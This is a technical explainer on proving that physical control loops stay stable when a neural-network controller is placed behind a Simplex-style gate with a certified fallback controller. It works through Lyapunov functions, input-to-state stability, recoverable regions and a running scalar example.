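# Proving that a gated learned controller keeps a system stable

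## What a gate before the actuators does and what stability means

Control engineers make physical systems such as aircraft, cars, chemical reactors and robot arms behave as intended by continuously measuring them and acting on them. They now want to run some of these machines with controllers produced by machine learning, usually neural networks, because a trained network can outperform a hand-designed controller on a difficult task. But nobody can predict what a large network will command in every situation, and the usual proofs of good behaviour require that knowledge. One option is to leave the network unproven and place a gate, a small and well-understood piece of software, between it and the motors. Engineers must then work out what they can prove about the whole machine if the network may send any command at all.

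### Plant, feedback and gate

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the plant will move. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity, and for a car on a straight road the position and the speed. The equations of motion give the rate at which the state changes:

x' = f(x, u, d)

Here x' is the time derivative of x, u is the command to the actuators (the motors, valves or control surfaces that act on the plant), and d is a disturbance, such as wind, that nobody controls.

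A feedback controller measures the state and computes the command from it, u = k(x). The command moves the plant, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next command. The closed loop consists of the plant and the controllers and gate that act on its measured state. Feedback can hold up a pole that would otherwise fall over, but it can also shake an otherwise steady machine to pieces if the corrections are too late or too strong. Stability is therefore a property of the whole loop, not of the controller alone.

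In a gated loop, commands come from the learned controller, which is the uncertified AI component, and in most designs also from a fallback controller, which is simpler and comes with a proof. A switching gate lets either the learned controller or the fallback controller drive the actuators. A filtering gate changes a proposed command as little as its constraints allow, so a command that already meets them passes through unchanged. A blending gate sends the actuators a weighted average, w·u_learned + (1 − w)·u_fallback, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the situation gets worse.

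### From Simplex to a production car

The switching gate is older than the current interest in neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described Simplex, a design they had developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to address the problem of upgrading software. Factories and defence contractors were keeping outdated control software because a bug in the new version could stop production or do worse. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output, but Sha and colleagues pointed out that this leads to a paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, however good the new version is, but upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

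Simplex does not require the programs to agree. Two controllers may send different commands as long as both keep the plant within its requirements, and a monitor checks the plant's state rather than the program's internals. Sha and colleagues sorted the states into operational states, mishap states (involving damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between. If the plant cannot safely shut down, a trusted safety unit handles all communication between the new software and the outside, so it can cut that software off. The group built a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and planted bugs in it. The group reported that the audience could improve the control performance but not degrade it.

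Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, addressed the control questions that the design raises and applied the design to a chemical vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later gave the clearest statement of the gate's rule. It may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but still possible to tell whether the resulting state lies within the simple controller's stability margin. The gate therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should fly within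 the secondary controller's stability envelope.

This rule also applies to learned controllers because it does not depend on how the command was produced. It does depend on the plant matching the one the designers analysed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because a damaged machine obeys different equations and the original fallback design may not suit them.

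The Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia's driving software is a recent example of the same arrangement. Nvidia describes an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving and a classical safety stack that runs in parallel. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), the company's chief executive said that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system", which is roughly a switching gate. Nvidia also presented the large Alpamayo model, which is meant as a teacher in the cloud; only smaller versions would eventually run in the car, as The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reported. There is little evidence so far that the gate works. Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated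 driving* points out that the companies' announcement of their extended partnership includes no independent safety results.

Huang also described a gate based on confidence, whereas Sha's gate switches according to the state of the plant. A network can have high confidence in a bad command, so a guarantee that must hold for every possible output of the network cannot rely on the network's own confidence. Some gates are operated by hand. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, reports test flights of an F-16 in which the pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control. The pilot's judgement does not provide the explicit switching rule that a proof needs.

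### Three grades of stability

Suppose the target is the state x = 0 and the closed loop, without disturbance, stays there once it arrives. Such a state is called an equilibrium. The definitions below describe what happens when the plant starts nearby, and |x| denotes its distance from the target.

The equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance, the state stays within that distance of the equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense because its swings after a small push stay small, even though they never die out.

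The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories also converge to it. Formally, convergence means there is an r > 0 such that |x(0)| < r implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞. The hanging pendulum with friction is asymptotically stable. The definition requires stability as well as convergence because in some systems every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some that start arbitrarily close to it first travel far away. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

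Exponential stability adds a rate. There are constants C, λ and r, all positive, such that

|x(t)| ≤ C·e^(−λt)·|x(0)| whenever |x(0)| < r.

An asymptotically stable system can converge much more slowly than an exponentially stable one. The system x' = −x³ is asymptotically stable, but starting from x = 1 it follows x(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t) and is still at about 0.07 after 100 units of time. From the same start, the exponentially stable system x' = −x is below 10⁻⁴³ by then. To know how long the fallback controller needs to bring the plant back, a designer needs some rate of convergence, which asymptotic stability alone does not guarantee.

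### Lyapunov's direct method

For most nonlinear plants nobody can solve the equations of motion, so nobody can check these definitions by writing down x(t). The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this in his doctoral thesis of 1892. His direct method replaces the trajectory by a single number, V(x), that behaves like stored energy. The function V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule, its rate of change along a trajectory is

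V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, k(x)),

where ∇V is the gradient, the vector of V's partial derivatives. This expression contains only the current state. If V' ≤ 0 near the target, the target is stable. If V' < 0 at every nearby state except the target itself, the target is asymptotically stable. A function that passes this test is a Lyapunov function.

Sublevel sets let us use a decreasing V to draw conclusions about trajectories. The sublevel set for a value c contains all states with V(x) ≤ c, like the part of a valley below a contour line. Suppose that V' < 0 everywhere on the contour V = c. A trajectory that left the set would have a last moment at which V equals c, with V above c immediately afterwards. V could not be falling at that moment, which contradicts V' < 0 on the contour. The sublevel set is therefore an invariant set, meaning that trajectories that start in it never leave.

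To prove stability for a given distance ε, we choose a positive c smaller than the lowest value of V on the sphere |x| = ε, then a δ small enough that V is below c everywhere within distance δ of the target. A trajectory that starts within δ can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise. The trajectory also converges to the target. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the state would stay in a closed, bounded region away from the target, where V' is below some fixed negative number, and V would drop below zero in finite time. The limit is therefore zero, so the state approaches the target.

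The system is exponentially stable if a|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ b|x|² for some positive a and b, and V' ≤ −2λV. Then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and |x(t)| ≤ √(b/a)·e^(−λt)·|x(0)|. For a proof to cover every starting state, V must also grow without limit as |x| does. Otherwise some sublevel sets are unbounded, and the state can diverge while V keeps decreasing.

A mass on a spring with friction illustrates the method and one of its limits. Let p be the position and v the velocity, with p' = v and v' = −p − cv, where c > 0 is the friction coefficient. The energy V = (p² + v²)/2 changes at the rate V' = pv + v(−p − cv) = −cv². This is never positive, so the resting position is stable. But V' is zero whenever the mass is momentarily still, even with the spring stretched, so this test does not prove that the mass converges to the resting position. An extension, LaSalle's invariance principle,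 proves convergence if the system cannot keep V' at zero anywhere except the resting position. That condition holds here because a stretched spring sets the mass moving again.

The direct method suits gated loops because, once the designer has fixed V, V's rate of change at a given state depends on the learned controller only through the command u that reaches the actuators. A gate can therefore evaluate a single command's effect on V at one moment without a model of the network.

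### Allowing for disturbances

Real plants never sit exactly at the target. At x = 0 a gust of wind pushes the state away again, so no loop with a persistent disturbance is asymptotically stable in the strict sense. Eduardo Sontag introduced the standard replacement, input-to-state stability, in 1989. A loop has this property if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the largest size of the disturbance up to time t. The function β grows with the initial distance and fades to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero at zero and increases with D. The effect of the starting point wears off, and what remains is an error in proportion, loosely speaking, to the disturbance. For the one-dimensional system x' = −ax + d with a > 0 the bound is explicit: |x(t)| ≤ e^(−at)·|x(0)| + D/a. Doubling the constant a halves the residual error.

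The matching Lyapunov condition requires V to fall only when |x| exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the disturbance. V then decreases until the state enters a sublevel set around the target, and the state stays there. This is practical stability, in which the state need only reach and stay within a known distance of the target. The full definition covers every starting state and every size of disturbance. An unstable plant with limited actuators cannot satisfy it, because a large enough disturbance, such as a strong gust, overpowers the actuators. Proofs for such plants use a local version that bounds both the starting state and the disturbance.

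Without a gate, the local version of the inequality usually can't bound the state of an unstable plant. The inequality would treat the learned controller's error, the difference between its command and the fallback command, as one more disturbance and bound the state in terms of its size. But an unrestricted network can make that error as large as the actuators permit and push in the worst direction indefinitely, and a disturbance that large is usually outside the range in which the local version holds.

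### A loop that flows and jumps

A switching gate makes the closed loop a hybrid system, which combines continuous flow with discrete jumps. The plant's state x still evolves continuously, but the loop now has a second variable, the active mode, which is either "learned" or "fallback". While the mode stays fixed, x follows one differential equation. When the gate acts, the mode jumps, and x keeps its value but starts to follow a different equation.

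Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, wrote the Simplex loop in this form at NASA's Langley Research Center and checked the reasoning in an interactive theorem prover. Their program repeats a simple choice. If a switch condition M holds, the learned controller runs, with M rechecked at least every τ units of time. If M fails, the fallback controller runs. To prove that a safety property S always holds, the designer picks an auxiliary condition G, which describes states that the fallback controller can handle, and proves three statements:

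- At the start, S holds, and so does at least one of M and G.
- From any state where S holds, every monitored run of the learned controller ends with S true and with M or G true.
- From any state where G holds, the fallback controller can run for any length of time without violating S.

The designer can treat the learned controller as a black box if they can prove the second statement from limits on its commands. These limits come from the actuators, so they apply regardless of what the network has learned.

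In a hybrid system, two modes that are each stable can still produce growing oscillations if the gate switches between them at the wrong times, because each switch can leave the plant with more "energy" as measured by the next mode's Lyapunov function. Designers often counter this with a dwell time, a minimum time that a mode must stay active after a switch.

### Staying out of forbidden states and returning to the target

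The property S in that framework specifies which states the system must avoid, but not where it should end up. Slagel and colleagues illustrate it with a car that drives toward a wall at position W and must stay at least a distance D away from it. The unverified controller may accelerate at any rate up to A, and the fallback controller brakes at rate A. Their condition G holds when the car has covered at most half of the distance W − D and its speed is at most √(A(W − D)). Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2A), which is then at most (W − D)/2, so the car stops at least D from the wall.

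Neither safety nor stability implies the other. As printed, the braking equations have no condition that ends the deceleration when the car comes to rest, so they allow a run in which the car stops, starts to reverse and accelerates away from the wall without limit. The safety property holds throughout this run, but the loop is unstable. An asymptotically stable loop can also be unsafe, because it may pass through a forbidden state on its way to the target.

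A Lyapunov function V can prove both that the plant avoids the forbidden states and that it returns to the target, provided one of V's sublevel sets lies entirely within the permitted states. If V decreases on the boundary of that set, the set is invariant, so a plant that starts inside it never reaches a forbidden state. Proving that the plant also returns to the target requires V to decrease throughout the interior as well. Barrier functions, a related tool, certify only that the state stays in a permitted set, so a proof that uses them alone does not show that the plant returns to the target.

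### The running example

One small plant is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with a gate:

x' = x + u + d

The state x is a single number and the target is x = 0. The command u must lie between −1 and 1, and the disturbance d can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The fallback controller commands u = −2x, clipped to between −1 and 1. At x = 0.3 it sends −0.6. At x = 0.8 the formula gives −1.6, so it sends −1.

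The plant resembles a pole balanced near the upright position, which falls faster the further it leans. With no command and no disturbance, the state grows as e^t and doubles about every 0.7 units of time. The learned controller may send any value between −1 and 1, including a constant +1 that drives the state away from zero as hard as the actuator can. The fallback controller can push no harder than that, so it can recover the plant only from a limited interval around zero, called its region of attraction. The gate has to act before the state leaves this interval.

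## Stating the claim and the misbehaviour it covers

A stability claim about a gated loop has to specify what the trajectories will do, where the plant may start and which commands the learned controller may propose. Two papers can both call a gated system stable and mean very different things, because one may allow the network to send any command the actuators accept while the other assumes that the network's commands are nearly correct.

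### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that the state stays in an allowed set S, so that x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0. As with the braking car, the operator learns what the plant will avoid but not where it will end up. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the goal of a switching gate as keeping the system from ever entering a state that violates a safety constraint or an operating limit. Checking only the current state is not enough because, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out, a state can satisfy every constraint even when no command can prevent a later violation. A car at full speed one metre from a wall is in such a state. The gate must therefore keep the plant in an invariant set inside S. Switching gates with a certified fallback controller can do this, and so can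 filtering gates, whether they use a barrier function or search for a safe path ahead at every step.

Boundedness means that |x(t)| ≤ B for some number B and all t ≥ 0. If the designer knows B, the operator gets a limit on speeds and loads. Any gate that keeps the state in a bounded set guarantees boundedness, but a gate that keeps it in an unbounded set may not. Suppose a cart has position p and speed v, the command sets its acceleration, and the allowed states are those with v ≥ p − 1. The target p = v = 0 is allowed. But a cart that starts at p = 2 must move at a speed of at least 1, and as p increases, so does the minimum speed. The cart can satisfy the constraint forever, but p − 1 then grows at least as fast as e^t. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that every linear plant with fewer actuators than state variables has some allowed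 set with this defect, whichever controller keeps the plant inside it.

Practical stability also requires the state to end up within a known distance R of the target and stay there. R gives the operator a measure of accuracy, but it is useful only if it is clearly smaller than the size of the allowed set. A switching gate can achieve practical stability by intervening close to the target, and a filtering gate can do so by forcing a Lyapunov function to decrease everywhere outside a small sublevel set.

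Convergence means that x(t) → 0. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) defines bounded convergence as convergence with a limit on how far the plant can move from the target. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a plant that starts within δ of the target at time 0 stays within ε of it. The paper suggests this property for collecting data, where each experiment should end at the target so that the next can begin. The limit depends only on the plant's distance from the target at time 0, so a plant that starts far away may reach the target, leave it again on the learned controller's command and come back later.

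Asymptotic stability from every time onward excludes such late excursions. The same δ must work for every starting time t₀, so a state within δ of the target at t₀ stays within ε of it from then on. A plant that has reached the target therefore remains there, as a driver expects of a lane-keeping system that has centred the car. Milios and colleagues obtain both this property and bounded convergence from a predictive filter by adding a constraint that makes a predicted cost fall.

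A gate built to support one claim does not automatically support a stronger one, even if the controller behind it is good. Milios and colleagues note that a plain predictive filter satisfies the constraints but does not guarantee stability. Mestres and colleagues show that a filter can cause problems even with a controller that would otherwise bring the plant to the target from every starting state. In one of their examples, a plant with three state variables returns to the target without any control, but must avoid a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units away. With the filter in place, the state can circle forever on the far side of the ball's surface. The filter can also create resting points other than the target on the boundary of the allowed set, where the plant stops permanently.

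### What the learned controller may do wrong

The running example allows the widest class of misbehaviour, which contains every signal within the actuator limits. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the network, and the gate can clip any command that exceeds the limits.

In a narrower class of misbehaviour, the learned controller outputs u = k(x) + e, where k is a controller with a stability proof and the error e satisfies |e| ≤ E. This describes a network trained to imitate a slower controller, provided someone has established the bound E.

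Another class consists of linear controllers, u = Kx, with a badly chosen gain K. Lu and Mo (2022) study such controllers, which a system may learn from noisy data, in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*. In the running example, u = −2x makes the state shrink as e^(−t), whereas u = +2x makes it grow as e^(3t) until the actuator saturates. A wrong gain can make the system highly unstable, but the command still fades to zero as the state approaches the target.

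Output can also freeze or arrive late. A frozen output is a constant command, for example because the program has crashed and the last value remains in memory. Late output is dangerous even if every command is correct, because the state has changed by the time the command arrives. If the running example receives u = −2x with a delay of τ seconds, the target becomes unstable once τ exceeds π/(3√3), or about 0.6 seconds.

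Both these timing faults belong to the widest class if the gate runs on its own clock and always has a command to send. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes one way to do this. The gate stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked for safety. If the controllers fail to produce a safe new sequence, because of a fault or because the computation takes too long, the gate uses the stored one.

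### For every sequence of proposed commands

A proof for the widest class has the following form, where R is the set of permitted starting states and U the set of commands the actuators accept:

for every x(0) in R and every sequence of proposed commands in U, the closed loop has the claimed property.

"Every sequence" includes those produced by a network that behaves perfectly for a year and then pushes the system the wrong way, and by one that an attacker has rewritten to exploit the gate's rules. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accordingly requires no guarantees from the high-performance controller.

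A claim about every feedback law u = k(x) does not cover every learned controller. A network that has memory, or that samples its output at random, can send different commands in the same state, so no single function k describes it.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. A useful bound B must be fixed before the sequence is chosen and hold for every sequence. If B may depend on the sequence, every trajectory can be bounded even though no single number bounds them all. Lu and Mo prove that the average cost stays finite for any learned gain, but their result is of this second type because the bound contains the gain and grows with it.

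Experiments can sample only a few command sequences. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a switching gate on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. In simulation, they reversed the steering command for three seconds in each run. Over four sets of 1,000 runs, the largest deviation was 0.982 metres. This is good evidence about reversed steering, but a reversed command may be far below the robot's turning limit of 6.5 radians per second in either direction. They also did three runs on the real robot, using a neural network trained on human driving. Such tests are valuable for finding errors in the plant model, but only a proof can cover the untested sequences.

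Even "every sequence" covers only proposed commands. A sensor fault that misleads the gate and the learned controller together is outside the claim.

### What a narrower class buys

Assumptions about the learned controller allow stronger conclusions. In the running example with d = 0, suppose the network sends the fallback command plus an error of at most 0.2, clipped to the actuator limits. From any start with |x| < 1, the state moves towards zero whenever |x| > 0.2, so the loop is practically stable without a gate. If the error is also at most half of |x|, it vanishes at the target and the state converges to zero.

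*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) contains a general stability theorem that compares the learned closed loop with a surrogate, a model that is stable by construction. If the learned loop is exponentially stable in some ball around the target, and everywhere outside the ball it differs from the surrogate by less than a bound that depends on the state, then the target is asymptotically stable from every starting state.

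Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, assume still more: a linear plant, an allowed set with one flat boundary, and a known linear controller that stabilises the plant by itself. Under these assumptions, they give conditions on the eigenvalues of the filtered system under which it is globally exponentially stable, has false resting points or diverges. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) similarly adds a restriction during training. It searches only over parameters that make the controller behind the filter stabilising, because the filter cannot guarantee this.

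For a large neural network these assumptions are usually unjustified. The bound E has to hold at every state the plant can reach, but a test set contains a finite number of states, and the error can be large between them even when the average error is low. The network's own mistakes can also carry the plant to states that its training data did not include. For networks trained by reinforcement learning without a model of the plant, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee and note that these methods do not model their errors explicitly. The linear-gain assumption fails because nothing forces a network to output zero at the target. In the running example, a network that sends −2x + 0.05 settles at x = 0.05 instead of zero.

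There are two sound ways to justify a narrow class. If the network is small enough, a verification program may be able to prove the error bound over the whole region. Or the gate can enforce the bound by clipping each proposed command to within E of the fallback command. The assumption then holds for every network, but the network has little freedom to improve on the fallback controller. Readers of a stability proof should check where E comes from, because a measured E supports a much weaker conclusion than one enforced by a gate.

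### A bounded loop that never settles

In the running example, a sensible switching gate does not make the state converge. Let d = 0 and measure time in seconds. The fallback controller can then recover the plant from any state with |x| < 1. The gate switches to the fallback controller when |x| reaches 0.8 and back to the learned controller when |x| falls to 0.2. The learned controller always outputs +1.

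Start at x = 0.2 with the learned controller in charge. The plant follows x' = x + 1, so x + 1 grows as e^t. It has to grow from 1.2 to 1.8, which takes

ln(1.8/1.2) = ln 1.5 = 0.405 s.

At 0.8 the fallback controller takes over. Its formula −2x asks for more than the actuator can supply until x has fallen to 0.5, so at first u = −1 and x' = x − 1. The distance 1 − x grows as e^t from 0.2 to 0.5, which takes ln 2.5 = 0.916 s. Below 0.5 the command is −2x and the plant follows x' = −x. The state falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in another ln 2.5. The whole descent takes

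2 ln 2.5 = 1.833 s.

The gate then returns control at x = 0.2, and the cycle repeats every 2.24 seconds for ever. Engineers call such a closed trajectory a limit cycle.

The state stays bounded whatever the learned controller sends. The gate stops it at |x| = 0.8 and the fallback controller brings it back, so a plant that starts with |x| ≤ 0.8 stays in that range. With the constant +1, however, the state does not converge to the target, because it never again falls below 0.2. Stability in the ε–δ sense also fails. Even a plant that starts exactly at the target reaches 0.8 after ln 1.8 = 0.588 s, so no δ is small enough for ε = 0.5.

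Every command in this cycle passes the gate's test. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls a command recoverable if it keeps the plant in the fallback controller's recoverable region during the next time step. At any state below 0.8, the command +1 meets that condition if the time step is shorter than about 0.1 seconds. With V = x², each fallback phase reduces V from 0.64 to 0.04, and each learned phase raises it to 0.64 again. Keeping the fallback controller on longer would bring the state closer to zero before the next rise, but would not prevent the rise. A gate that only protects recoverability therefore does not guarantee asymptotic stability. Convergence requires a further rule that stops the learned controller from endlessly undoing the fallback controller's progress.

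The learned controller can also prevent convergence without triggering the gate. If it sends u = −x, then x' = 0 and the plant stays wherever it is, for example at 0.5. An operator who sees no interventions in the log cannot conclude that the plant is approaching its target.

Jäger and colleagues overlook this point in their stability proof for a robot. Their gate returns control to the learned controller once the robot is inside an ellipsoid around the path, and they argue that stability then holds under arbitrary switching because all modes share one Lyapunov function. That theorem requires the function to decrease in every mode, including the learned one, but they show the decrease only under the fallback controller. In one setting on a circular track, the gate intervened 28 times although the team had injected at most ten faults, so it must have taken over repeatedly during some faults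 or when there was none. The robot stayed within 0.94 metres of the path, which supports a claim that its deviation is bounded but not that it converges to the path.

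## Certifying the fallback controller and the region it can recover

To define the gate's switching rule, engineers must know the states from which the fallback controller returns the plant to its target without violating a constraint. These states form the recoverable region, R.

Damare, Roy and colleagues base their safety proof on such a region in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. When the plant is in R at the start of a control period, the gate passes a proposed command only if the plant would avoid every forbidden state during that period and finish it in R. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the plant is still in R, and keeps it there. Either way, the plant is in R when the next period begins, so if it starts in R, the same argument applies to every later period. The proof requires the fallback controller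 only to keep the plant safe, but the argument also works if the controller must return the plant to its target.

This argument does not rely on any property of the network, so it depends on R. If the engineers' estimate of R includes even one state from which the fallback controller fails, the proof is invalid, because some sequence of commands may steer the plant to that state. If the estimate is too small, the proof still holds, but the gate intervenes earlier than necessary. Engineers therefore look for the largest set they can prove lies inside the true region.

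### Linear plants

Suppose that the plant obeys x' = A₀x + Bu and the fallback controller commands u = Kx. The closed loop is then x' = Ax, with A = A₀ + BK. A natural candidate for the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and ᵀ marks the transpose. Its rate of change is

V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

To make this negative, the designer picks a positive definite matrix Q, meaning that xᵀQx > 0 for every x except zero, and solves the Lyapunov equation

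AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. This is a set of ordinary linear equations in the entries of P. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the equation has exactly one solution, and that P is positive definite. Otherwise no positive definite solution exists. The equation therefore settles whether the loop is stable, and when it is, V' = −xᵀQx.

Without limits, this V would prove stability from every starting state. Real plants have limits on the state and the command, and each can usually be written as |gᵀx| ≤ b for some vector g. For a command limit, g is the corresponding row of K. The largest value of gᵀx on the sublevel set xᵀPx ≤ c is √(c·gᵀP⁻¹g), so the set respects the limit if

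c ≤ b²/(gᵀP⁻¹g).

The designer computes this bound for every limit and takes the smallest. Inside the resulting ellipse the command never saturates, so the linear equations apply, V decreases, and the plant stays within its limits all the way to the target.

Take a pole balanced near the upright position, with lean p and angular velocity v, in units that make the equations simple:

p' = v, v' = p + u.

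The limits are |p| ≤ 0.5, |v| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1, and the fallback controller commands u = −2p − 2v. The closed-loop matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −2), and both its eigenvalues are −1. With the identity matrix as Q, the solution P has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which gives

V = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v² and V' = −p² − v².

The inverse of P has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 3). The lean limit allows c up to 0.25/1 = 0.25, and the velocity limit allows c up to 1/3. For the command limit, g = (−2, −2) and gᵀP⁻¹g = 8, so c can be at most 1/8. The command limit is the tightest, so the certified region is the ellipse V ≤ 0.125, with an area of 0.56.

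A different Q gives a larger region for the same controller. If Q has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the solution is V = p² + pv + 0.5v². The best c is again 0.125, but the ellipse now touches both the lean limit and the command limit, and its area is 0.79, which is 41% larger than before. Software can search over all suitable P for the largest ellipse.

Even this ellipse leaves out part of the true region. The fallback controller recovers the pole from every state with |p| ≤ 0.5 and |p + v| ≤ 0.5, a parallelogram with an area of 1. For a pole that starts at rest, the first ellipse certifies leans up to 0.29 and the second up to 0.35, but the controller recovers from leans up to 0.5.

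### The recoverable region of the running example

The running example, x' = x + u + d, has one state variable, so its Lyapunov equation is a single line. With A = −1 and Q = 1 the solution is P = 1/2, which gives V = x²/2. The fallback command −2x stays within the actuator limits only for |x| ≤ 0.5, so the linear procedure certifies that interval and no more. A larger region requires a calculation of V' that includes the clipped command and the disturbance:

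V' = x(x + u + d).

For |x| ≤ 0.5 the command is −2x, and the worst disturbance of size 0.1 gives

V' ≤ −|x|(|x| − 0.1).

For larger |x| the controller pushes back with its full strength of 1, so

V' ≤ −|x|(0.9 − |x|).

V therefore falls whenever |x| is between 0.1 and 0.9. From any start with |x| < 0.9, the state approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.1, and once inside it never leaves. This is practical stability with a known distance of 0.1. If the disturbance stays at +0.1, a state that starts above 0.1 converges to 0.1 but never reaches it.

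No other controller with these limits can recover a larger region. If x > 0.9 and d = 0.1, the strongest possible correction is u = −1, so x' is at least x − 0.9, which is positive, and the state grows without bound. At exactly x = 0.9, the full command only holds the state constant. The recoverable region is therefore |x| < 0.9, compared with |x| < 1 without the disturbance.

The worst disturbance also slows recovery. The descent from 0.8 to 0.2 takes 2 ln 4 = 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds without a disturbance. From 0.89, the plant needs ln 40 = 3.69 seconds just to reach 0.5. The recovery time grows without limit as the starting state approaches 0.9.

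### Polynomials, contraction and reachable sets

If the plant is nonlinear, engineers can still linearise it at the target and solve the Lyapunov equation. The resulting V decreases in some neighbourhood of the target, but solving the equation does not give its size. To determine that, they must show that V' is negative at all of the infinitely many points in a region.

Sum-of-squares programming does this with algebra. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. The software looks for a polynomial V and a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, such that

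−V'(x) − ε|x|² − s(x)·(c − V(x))

is also a sum of squares, for some small ε > 0. Wherever V ≤ c, the last term subtracts something non-negative, so −V' must be at least ε|x|². A similar condition makes V positive. The result is a proof for the entire sublevel set.

To test whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, the software searches for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The matrix grows quickly with the number of states. For a polynomial of degree 6, it has 10 rows with two states and 286 with ten. The plant's equations must also be polynomial. Damare and colleagues used an exact change of coordinates to make them polynomial for the voltage controller of a small power grid, but such a change is not always available.

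The method can also fail to certify some stable plants. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, and some stable plants have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) cites a plant with two state variables and cubic equations that returns to its target from every starting state, although no polynomial V of any degree proves it.

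Contraction analysis asks whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the closed loop, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. With a constant P, the condition is that

J(x)ᵀP + P·J(x)

is negative definite at every state in the region. This is the left-hand side of the Lyapunov equation with J(x) in place of A. If the condition holds in an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c around the target, V = xᵀPx decreases there and the ellipse is invariant.

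For example, gravity on a real pole acts through sin p rather than p, so J has rows (0, 1) and (−a, −2), where a = 2 − cos p always lies between 1 and 3. With the second P from above, the matrix to check has rows (−a, −a/2) and (−a/2, −1). It is negative definite because its diagonal is negative and its determinant, a − a²/4, is positive for every a between 0 and 4. This certifies the ellipse with area 0.79 for the real pole as well as for the linear model.

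For more complicated plants, a computer bounds J over small boxes of states and splits any box where the bound is too loose. Each check takes little computation, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. A constant P also restricts the certified region to an ellipsoid, and Jäger and colleagues point out that the true region may be asymmetric or non-convex.

Reachability analysis needs no Lyapunov function for most of the region. The software computes a set that encloses every state the plant could reach from a box of starting states. If that set avoids the forbidden states and eventually fits inside a small region that another method has certified, the whole box is recoverable. Jäger and colleagues use a contraction ellipsoid as the small region. The calculation also gives an upper bound on the recovery time. The union of successful boxes can have any shape.

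The drawback is the wrapping effect. At each time step, the software encloses a curved set in a simpler shape, and the excess accumulates until the enclosure is too large to prove anything. Smaller boxes and more flexible shapes reduce the excess but require more computation. Another version solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid, working backwards from the target. This approximates the boundary of the true region closely, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per axis, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion.

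### Why a trained Lyapunov function needs a verifier

A neural network can also represent V, which then need not be an ellipse or a polynomial. Training samples states and penalises the network wherever V is not positive or does not decrease. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), which started much of the current work, trains the controller and V together and checks the result with a solver. If the check fails, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a state that violates the conditions, and training continues with that state included. A controller that passes such a check can serve as the fallback controller even though it is a network.

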